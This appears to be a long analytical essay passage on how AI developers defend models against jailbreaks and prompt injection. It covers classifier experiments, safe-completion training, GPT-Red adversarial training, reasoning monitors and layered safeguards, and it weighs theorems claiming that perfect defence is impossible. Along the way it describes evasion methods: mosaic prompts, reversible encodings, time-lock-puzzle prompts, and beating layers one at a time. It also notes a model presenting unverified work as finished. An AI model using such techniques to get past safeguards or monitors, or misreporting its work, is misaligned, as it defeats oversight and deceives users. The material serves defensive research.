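The best evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments in which Anthropic sent the same attacks to the same model with and without classifiers. In one, a random sample of prompts from the first bounty succeeded 16% of the time on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training, and 14% of the time on the version with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Nothing else changed, so the classifiers must have caused the fall.

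The 14% probably understates how easy the model was to jailbreak without classifiers. The attackers were trying to get past the classifiers, and often did so by changing the question until the answer was no longer harmful. Without classifiers, they could have asked more directly.

But this was the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so over-refusal could explain much of its success. The second experiment largely deals with that objection. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and sent them to a later version of the model. Without classifiers, 86% succeeded, compared with 4.4% with the improved classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The system also blocked over 95% of the prompts that used types of attack left out of its training data. These prompts did not adapt to the defences, however, and people found a universal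 jailbreak in the public challenge soon afterwards.

In the same study, the trained classifiers did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that Anthropic had only instructed to act as a classifier. They improved further with more training data, more kinds of disguise and larger classifier models. A company that copied the design but had less data would therefore probably get weaker protection.

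Comparisons between the versions in the table are much weaker evidence. The final system had only one vulnerability, but that could easily be luck. If it were as easy to break as the 2025 design, it would have at most one of the two systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities about one time in seven. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about one time in 22, so the newer designs are probably somewhat harder to break.

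Even then, the design may not be the reason, because Anthropic changed other things between tests. The systems protected Sonnet 3.7, then Opus 4 twice, then Sonnet 4.5. For the last two tests the company replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The samples should have made the attackers more effective. The lower payments may have led them to report fewer partial successes, which also count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic argues that the change of model made little difference because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The 2025 experiment supports this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but later models may be better at refusing on their own.

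Anthropic has described changes to the classifiers for Fable 5 but has not published a test with and without them. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. This shows that the company can respond within weeks to an attack it knows about, but it is little evidence of how well the classifiers would block unknown attacks.

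The biology classifier has changed more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, before the August update, when the system was still diverting almost everything to do with biology. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still catches harmful requests in general, but it gives no results for jailbreaks. If the narrower classifier proved just as hard to get past, that would be good evidence that Fable 5's resistance in biology doesn't depend on over-refusal.

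It is also unclear how often Fable 5's safeguards interrupt ordinary users compared with the January system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. This can't be compared directly with the January system's 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the safeguards, a session of 100 queries would trigger them about 5% of the time. Fable 5's safeguards also cover cyberattacks, which the January system did not.

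Other companies use similar designs. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has described a fast first classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second stage that needs more compute and runs only if it is. Google DeepMind also puts probes in front of larger classifiers, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review. Yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology, so a two-stage system is evidently not enough. The difference may lie in the subjects the classifiers cover, their training data or their thresholds. Companies publish much less about those choices than about the design.

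## Training, monitoring of reasoning, and how layers combine

The chemistry results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that filters on requests can't explain all of the resistance FAR.AI measured. OpenAI has described three training methods that could account for some of it. Developers can also monitor a model's reasoning, ban accounts, and refuse requests that merely resemble dangerous ones.

### Reasoning about the rules and answering in part

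Older safety training taught a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. The company's o3 model refused a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but fully answered the same question when it read like an engineering exercise. The model was responding to the user's apparent purpose, which an attacker can fake.

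OpenAI had already trained o3 by deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. OpenAI adds the relevant rules to each training request, instructs a model to consult them, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

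That method still ended in a choice between complying and refusing. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completion, in which the model can also give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. One automatic grader scores each answer for safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the rules to 1 for none. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

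Suppose a complete answer to a dangerous question gets h = 1 and s = 0, a flat refusal gets h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a general explanation that refers the user to professional guidance gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. A false cover story should help an attacker less than before, because the safety score depends on what the answer would enable someone to do.

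Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left the others about as safe as before, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness in 53% of cases and the other model in 30%.

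The remaining mistakes tended to be less serious. On a set of biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways.

All of this is evidence that the model handles ambiguous questions better, but it doesn't show whether the model resists jailbreaks, because the requests came from ordinary traffic and nobody was adapting them to get past the model. The comparison with o3 also can't show how much reasoning about rules helps, since o3 did that too.

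In OpenAI's biology tests, which score the model without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. It avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.6% for GPT-5.4. It responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Over-refusal by the model itself therefore can't explain much of its resistance in biology, although its filters may still block harmless requests.

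### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist those and little else. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe how OpenAI addresses this by training a second model to keep inventing new attacks. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which usually means planting instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model reads while working for a user. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user is then the victim.

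In each round of training, the software picks a task, a defending model and a place where GPT-Red may insert text. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When it submits the final version, automatic checks reject any attack that a real attacker couldn't have carried out. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Both models learn from the outcome, so each has to keep adapting to the other. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many different defenders. The whole process took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

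A controlled experiment on a smaller model supports the design. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning did better on new tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could revise its drafts.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became much harder to hijack. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios OpenAI had kept out of training, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. One difficult kind of attack uses text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

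The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker, and the large gains OpenAI has published are for a different problem. Wallace and colleagues built exercises in which GPT-Red steers a conversation towards forbidden help, but they say it has had less training on these. They also rejected attacks that didn't look like plausible conversations, which rules out many real jailbreaks. OpenAI's own jailbreak test uses attackers who adapt over several turns, and runs the model without its full set of production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on it as GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that the method fails against jailbreaks, because OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every model since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.5.

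### Why the reasoning gives an attack away

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch an encoded harmful answer, because the model usually works out what to write in ordinary language before encoding it. The monitor can also catch disguised requests that a small filter can't decode, because a large model often can decode them and then tends to discuss them openly in its reasoning. To get past the monitor, an attacker would have to control the reasoning, which they never see.

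Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model itself, but that "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. If he could have only one safeguard, he would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer. Next, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse, partly because this gives the monitor more to read. A model might reason that it should help with anthrax because the user claims to work for the government, and a monitor can recognise that as a bad excuse.

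FAR.AI's comparison offers some indirect support. Timm and colleagues asked each model whether the requests were harmful, and for almost every request about chemistry and explosives, every model answered that it was. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise the plain requests as dangerous, but were still easy to jailbreak in both domains. A separate check used only to judge whether the exchange was harmful might have caught many of those attacks, if it could recognise the harmful content despite the disguise.

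OpenAI has measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps with a different problem, detecting misbehaviour that no user asked for, such as destroying someone's work. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. But GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned to be open about a failure and then presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases, which is a good reason to read the answer as well.

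Those tests don't show what would happen if an attacker tried to make the reasoning look innocent. OpenAI says its live misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 Sol checks prompts and generated text, but doesn't specify whether that includes the hidden reasoning, so it is also unclear whether reasoning monitors protect the model. Gleave's ranking is based on FAR.AI's experience of attacking many systems and may well be right, but GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance isn't clear evidence for it.

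### Account bans and wide margins

After reviewing a suspicious account, OpenAI can tighten its filters for that account, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the others.

Bans only work if new accounts are hard to get. Anthropic bars people in China from creating accounts, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, and points to marketplaces where resellers offer them. He suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before an account can use the latest model.

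Suppose a provider required this deposit and banned each account after 100 suspicious attempts. An automated search that needed 78,000 tries, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's exchange classifier, would use up 780 accounts and cost the attacker up to $390,000 in deposits. An expert who needed only 500 tries would lose at most $2,500. A deposit would therefore do much more to stop brute-force searches than to stop skilled attackers.

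Developers can also refuse anything close to a dangerous subject. Fable 5's system passed Gleave's question about sake to Opus 4.8 because it had put the whole subject off limits, not because a safeguard had identified a threat. A jailbreak built around a biology question can't work on Fable 5 if the question never reaches it.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, which refused only 6.6% of the harmless items in the BioFirewall study. So a very wide safety margin was probably not necessary to withstand FAR.AI's fixed attacks. It may help against people who adapt their attacks, but it isn't sufficient. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, yet the British testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

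Gleave expects developers to set wide safety margins mainly around subjects that bring in little revenue. Few of their customers ask about pathogens, but many pay for help with programming, which can look much like hacking.

### What a second layer adds

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second safeguard adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, the share that gets past both is

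m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. When both miss rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the share that gets through, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 3.7%.

Failures can be correlated even if the safeguards have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to spot. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each safeguard misses 5% of those, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 55% of them. Each safeguard misses 10% overall, as before. Even if the failures are independent within each group, 3.25% of attacks now get past both, and more than nine-tenths of those are hard.

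A probe's failures are more directly linked to the main model's, because the probe reads that model's activations. An attack that leads the model to represent a request as harmless may both make the model comply and keep the probe from detecting it. Gleave warns that relying on probes weakens defence in depth for this reason. A classifier that uses a separate model to read the text is less exposed to this problem, which may be why Anthropic's probe worked better when combined with such a classifier.

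OpenAI uses both kinds of classifier on GPT-5.6 Sol, and sends a conversation for closer review if either flags it. It also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the versions of GPT-5.6 it released in August 2026.

Published figures can be used to check roughly how independent such failures are. OpenAI reports how many high-risk conversations its monitor catches from the prompt, from the answer, and overall. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested filters alone and in combination, using five static attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. In their rows of the table, the miss rate is the attacks' success rate with the filters on divided by their success rate without them.

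| Safeguards combined | Tested by | First misses | Second misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on prompt and answer, biology | OpenAI | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Checks on prompt and answer, cyber | OpenAI | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Two classifiers that read the answer | Luo and Han | 33.0% | 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Filter for improbable text, and a prompt classifier | Luo and Han | 80.8% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 30.4% |
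| A pair of input filters, and a pair of answer filters | Luo and Han | 17.7% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's check on the prompt added almost nothing to its check on the answer, which is not very surprising, since the same monitoring system does both. The calculation assumes that all three of OpenAI's figures cover the same conversations, and that the overall figure counts a conversation if either check catches it. For the other rows, the "if independent" column is approximate, because Luo and Han averaged over several attacks and allowed each one many tries.

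Only one pair of safeguards blocked more attacks than it would have if the two had failed independently. It combined a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as random strings, with a small classifier for malicious prompts. These methods are very different and probably catch different attacks. Adding similar filters helped less. With four classifiers checking the answer, 12.4% of otherwise successful attacks still got through, compared with about 2.7% if the classifiers had failed independently.

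Extra layers can also block more harmless requests, because any one of them can stop an answer. Luo and Han tested their combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The largest stack, with five filters and a safety reminder in the prompt, cut attack success by 100% on one model and 96% on the other. But it refused about 8% of 250 harmless questions, many of them close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Without the defences, neither model refused any. A stack of two input filters refused only 1.2% and cut attack success by 90% and 85%.

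Gleave has found that even layers of quite different design are fairly correlated. He thinks almost any one of them could catch at least 80% of attacks if a developer built it well, and he would rather have a few strong safeguards than many weak ones.

All these figures somewhat overstate how well the defences work, because Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and nobody revised them to get past the filters. An attacker who adapts may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose that one variation in 100 gets past each of two independent layers. Someone trying variations blindly needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get past both. Someone who can see which layer stopped each attempt can work on the first until a variation gets past it, and then on the second. That takes about 200 attempts if the second change doesn't undo the first. OpenAI gave the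 British testers live feedback of this kind, so the number of attempts they needed may have been closer to the sum of the attempts for each layer than to the product.

### Which layer does the work

OpenAI says its layers are more robust together than any one is alone. That is almost certainly true, but outsiders normally attack the complete system, and a blocked attack doesn't reveal what every other layer would have done. Developers can switch layers off to find out, but they have published few such tests, and the results are mixed.

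In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection and refusal training provided very little. OpenAI's test on the CyberGym exercises looks similar, because its best universal jailbreak left the model almost as capable as before until OpenAI switched on blocking. But this was the strongest jailbreak OpenAI had found, and the training may have defeated many weaker ones.

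Gleave's experience suggests that training can do more. He says that some of the best models have become hard to jailbreak even without external safeguards. When Luo and Han considered testing the strongest closed models, the attacks rarely worked in pilot runs, which left little for an added filter to improve. However, they attribute this to the providers' extensive internal safety mechanisms, which may include filters as well as training.

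Even removing one layer at a time can mislead a tester about how much each layer matters. Suppose a model's refusals and a classifier stop exactly the same 90% of attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still stops those attacks, so the tester might conclude that neither matters. But if both are removed, every attack succeeds. To avoid this mistake, a developer has to test combinations of layers. Four layers that can each be on or off make 16 versions of the system, and attackers would need time to adapt to each one.

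Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They could let outsiders run one. OpenAI has already switched off its biological filters for SecureBio, though that was to measure the model's capabilities rather than its resistance to jailbreaks. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for some individual defences, above all Anthropic's classifiers, but not yet as an explanation of why these two models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. A company that wanted to match them would have to copy every layer because it wouldn't know which ones it needed.

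## Arguments that complete defence is impossible

Several theorems each show that some kind of defence can't be perfect. They seem to imply that attackers can always get through cheaply, which would make copying every layer a poor investment. But Premise 1 of FAR.AI's argument only requires jailbreaks to be slow and expensive, so a theorem threatens it only by ruling that out too.

### Drawing out rare behaviour with a long prompt

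Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋). Before the user types anything, the bad source has a small weight, α:

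P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

A prompt shifts these weights. If it reads like the bad source's work, the model becomes more likely to continue as the bad source would. The number β measures how different the two sources are, and each sentence from the bad source multiplies that source's odds by about e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After four sentences the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the good source, but after five they are about 72 to 1 in favour of the bad one.

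For the exact result, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad source's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With the same α and β, and ε at 0.1, the length is about five sentences. Training that made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one would also add 1.4.

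The researchers tested this on Llama 2. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it to write the prompts. The ordinary chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The most demanding assumption is that α stays the same however long the text becomes. Suppose that after every bad sentence, however many came before, a model has at least a 10% chance of going back to refusing. The chance of n bad sentences in a row is then at most 0.9^n, which eventually falls below any fixed α. Such a model can't contain a source that always behaves badly, so the proof wouldn't apply to it. Llama 2 behaved worse as the prompts grew longer, but a developer might be able to train a newer model to go back to refusing.

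If the assumptions do hold, training alone can neither prevent every jailbreak nor force attackers to use long prompts, since a few sentences are enough. But the theorem is about the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of finding it, and it doesn't cover classifiers. The prompts in the proof are samples of the bad behaviour itself, which an input classifier should easily detect, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a disguised version would also work. It also concerns only the next sentence, whereas an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs a long and accurate answer.

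A newer paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), concerns the best result any training method could achieve with a given starting model and a given measure of good answers. A developer could use this limit to judge how much its training might improve, but it isn't an estimate of the resources an attacker would need.

### Judging what a text means

Developers can supplement imperfect training with a filter that recognises harmful text by its meaning, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such filter can be fully reliable. Its first argument applies to texts that contain computer programs and relies on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem states that no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether it will behave in some particular way, unless all programs do or none do.

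Suppose a bakery wants a filter that blocks any program that prints its secret cake recipe. Somebody submits a program that runs a long calculation and prints the recipe if the calculation finishes. The filter must determine whether it will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out very little in practice, because it only excludes a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. A filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking any program it can't show to be harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept this, though they point out that detecting viruses is still hard.

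Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the user can get the model to write in any reversible code. "The cake was lovely" could then be an ordinary remark or the secret recipe in a code the user knows. A filter that checks only the answer can't distinguish the two, so it would have to block everything to stop every possible encoding of the recipe.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the filter sees only the answer. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, which is why Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover systems that combine inputs and outputs, and they did not consider methods that read a model's internal activations. They argue that a filter may have to run the model to predict what a complicated request will produce.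 But the provider runs the model anyway, and can check its reasoning and activations before sending the answer.

### Assembling harmful help from harmless parts

The third argument in *LLM Censorship* is harder to answer. Suppose the bakery's AI model refuses to reveal the cake recipe. A rival baker asks it how to make an almond sponge, a coffee cream and a chocolate glaze, each in a separate conversation. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers give the rival the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. When a filter judges each conversation separately, there is no reason to block any of them.

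The rival must already know that the cake is made of those three layers, or persuade the model to reveal that too. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that any text can be built from letters, but a model that supplies the letters tells the user nothing new. Mosaic prompts therefore help an expert who lacks a few pieces more than a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

In the most extreme version, an attacker could extract a forbidden text through yes-or-no questions, each revealing one binary digit. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 24,000 questions. The input filter would have to let all of them through, even though they refer to a text the model isn't supposed to reveal, and a monitor on the account would have thousands of chances to notice the attack. So this version shows only that a perfect defence is impossible.

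The ordinary version can be cheap, and a more accurate filter wouldn't stop it, because each answer is harmless on its own. Providers can look for patterns across conversations, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but an attacker can split the questions between several accounts or companies and find some of the answers in a textbook. The main protection is that the attacker has to plan the questions and combine the answers.

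Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat misuse as a problem of computer security, where engineers routinely reduce risks that they can't eliminate, for example by monitoring users and limiting what each one can access. They also describe a system that accepts only requests from an approved list and gives only approved answers. Such a system would be much safer, but it would be little more than a large lookup table.

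### Filters that are weaker than the model

Providers usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such filter on prompts can work. They use a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message quickly but takes a long computation to open. The model can open a harmful prompt sealed this way, but the filter can't do enough computation to tell it from an ordinary prompt. The filter therefore has to let it through or block ordinary prompts too.

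The best-known puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, then repeats this with the result, perhaps many millions of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give n. For example, if n is 55 and the starting number is 2, somebody who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out that a million squarings leave the same remainder as four squarings, which is 31. When n has hundreds of digits, finding the primes is far too hard for anybody else.

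In the proof, an attacker encodes a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in innocent-looking text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues show that the filter can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, even if its designers trained it by asking the model as many questions as they had time for.

The theorem does not, however, establish how much effort it takes to attack an ordinary model, because its proof uses a specially constructed one that searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message inside. Attacking that model takes little effort, and no prompt filter weaker than the model could change that.

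Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A milder form of the same gap already exists, since strong models can read ciphers that defeat the weaker models a provider might use as filters.

Even for the special model, a provider could look for the request beyond the prompt. The model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the request, so a probe on its activations or a monitor of its reasoning might detect what the prompt filter missed. An output filter might also recognise the answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem that covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it applies only where the harm itself is hard to recognise. They say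 an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are fairly easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that quietly excludes certain groups of customers.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. This is a reason to use probes and better training alongside filters, but it doesn't justify abandoning defence. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. The objection is weaker when the provider trusts its model but not all of its users, because it can ask the same model to judge the conversation, as Anthropic does with Claude's self-assessments. However, an attacker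 who has persuaded the model to help may also have persuaded it that the request is harmless.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and AI systems made major discoveries in the relevant mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm beats this bound but does not give fast algorithms for all problems in the wider class NP.

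Ball and colleagues did not assume this hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect their theorems. A proof that P equals NP would affect them, because it would mean that quick ways to open the puzzles exist. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that whether P equals NP is still an open question. The new algorithm is also no help to a filter in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

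The discoveries in cryptography bear more directly on the assumptions. The standard puzzle relies on the same kind of large number as RSA, a widely used encryption method, while newer puzzles rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In July, an attack discovered by AI roughly halved the security, measured in bits, of a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. But the attack still takes exponential time and doesn't carry over to the related Falcon scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours of a break in RSA were false. Of four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November, one describes a new quantum attack on lattice encryption that is far too slow to use, and the other three support the security of such systems.

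Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to call for a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Government agencies have said that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*. On the public evidence, the assumptions behind the theorem still stand, but outsiders can't tell what the unpublished work might change. Even if it did undermine the proof, a provider would need to solve the puzzles in the moment before the model answers, which is much harder than showing that a faster method exists.

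### Whether defenders now have the advantage

A theorem about whether some attack exists doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders have the easier job. Gleave argues that defenders now have the advantage, partly because of the length of a harmful answer. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a jailbroken model has to keep helping through thousands of words without any monitor detecting it, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to cause only one wrong label.

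A mediocre monitor can give good protection against long answers. Suppose a harmful answer is 3,000 words long and a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each 100-word passage. An attacker who needed only one passage would succeed 80% of the time. If the monitor's chances of catching each passage are independent, all 30 would get through only about once in 800 attempts (0.8^30). The attacker may also have to get past refusal training and account bans. Gleave thinks the problem becomes much easier if developers are willing to refuse some requests close to the dangerous ones.

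But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A code or cover story that gets past the monitor in the first passage will probably get past it in the next, so the length of the answer may add much less protection than this calculation implies.

Mosaic prompts, which split a task into small, unconnected questions, are another way round the difficulty. An attacker who could ask for the 30 passages separately, and retry whenever the monitor caught one, would need only about 38 requests on average. The monitor would catch seven or eight of them, giving the provider a chance to notice the pattern and ban the account. Gleave's answer is that a model is much less useful to people who have to split up their work this way. This is a good answer for a novice with a long project, but less convincing for an expert who needs only one missing step.

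Very long conversations could help either attackers or defenders. Gleave says that a very long input can build up pressure on a model and take it far from the short conversations on which developers mostly train it to refuse. Covering all the possibilities in training becomes exponentially harder as the permitted input grows. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' result that longer prompts do more to bring out bad behaviour. But attackers also find it harder to hide what they are doing over a long project. A narrow question about chemistry may seem innocent until the same person asks how to keep the fumes from attracting the police. Gleave thinks developers could do much more to train models to notice such signs.

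The record of successful attacks is a more direct objection. British government testers kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Gleave accepts that a persistent, well-funded expert can still break the leading models. But Gleave's claim is that defenders have the advantage if they use "the right technologies", and even the leading companies don't yet use all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have developed somewhat different safeguards, and Gleave thinks combining the best of both would make their models considerably harder to jailbreak.

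That is a forecast, and researchers who designed defences for image classifiers were also confident until adaptive attacks broke those defences. Gleave's reason for expecting a different outcome is plausible, because long harmful answers give a monitor more to detect. It applies best where developers can refuse a whole subject with little downside, and much less well to dual-use requests. Gleave doubts that safeguards will ever prevent misuse completely, and expects them mainly to allow time for other protections, such as getting hospitals to update their computers within days instead of a year or more, and developing vaccines faster.

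## What can pass from one developer to another

A company could copy some parts of a rival's safeguards much more easily than others. Premise 3 of FAR.AI's argument is that other developers can obtain the defences and would gain similarly from them. These defences include at least four things: the idea, the training recipe and data, a finished component, and the organisation that keeps testing and repairing the system.

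Ideas for defences already spread freely between developers. Anthropic has published its classifier designs, and OpenAI has described how it trains models to reason about rules and to resist an automated attacker. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that companies are more open about their safeguards than about their models' architecture or training data. Reading a paper is easy, but a company still needs people who can tell which ideas suit its own model.

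Recipes and data are only partly public. Anthropic has released its written rules for chemical weapons and explained how it turns rules into training examples, but it hasn't released the examples. Any developer could use those examples by running the text through its own model and training a new classifier on the results. But a probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so another developer would have to train its own probe. Gleave thinks that sharing data sets, or just the recipes for generating them, would help a good deal. Training code is harder to share because it depends on each company's internal systems.

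A finished component, such as a classifier that reads text, can work with any model. The company that adopts it pays to run it on every request and must set its thresholds and test it on its own users' traffic.

An organisation that can find and fix weaknesses is the hardest thing for another developer to copy. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July, according to Timm and colleagues. Both companies had therefore been finding and fixing weaknesses for at least a year when FAR.AI tested their models. Gleave says a developer should start work on safeguards about a year before it needs them, because it takes that long to improve them through repeated outside testing. A company can hire testers, but it also needs staff who will act on what the testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that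 OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of one leading developer building on another's ideas. Google DeepMind built the probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends, not the model's answer. Google DeepMind published the work in January as a case study for other developers.

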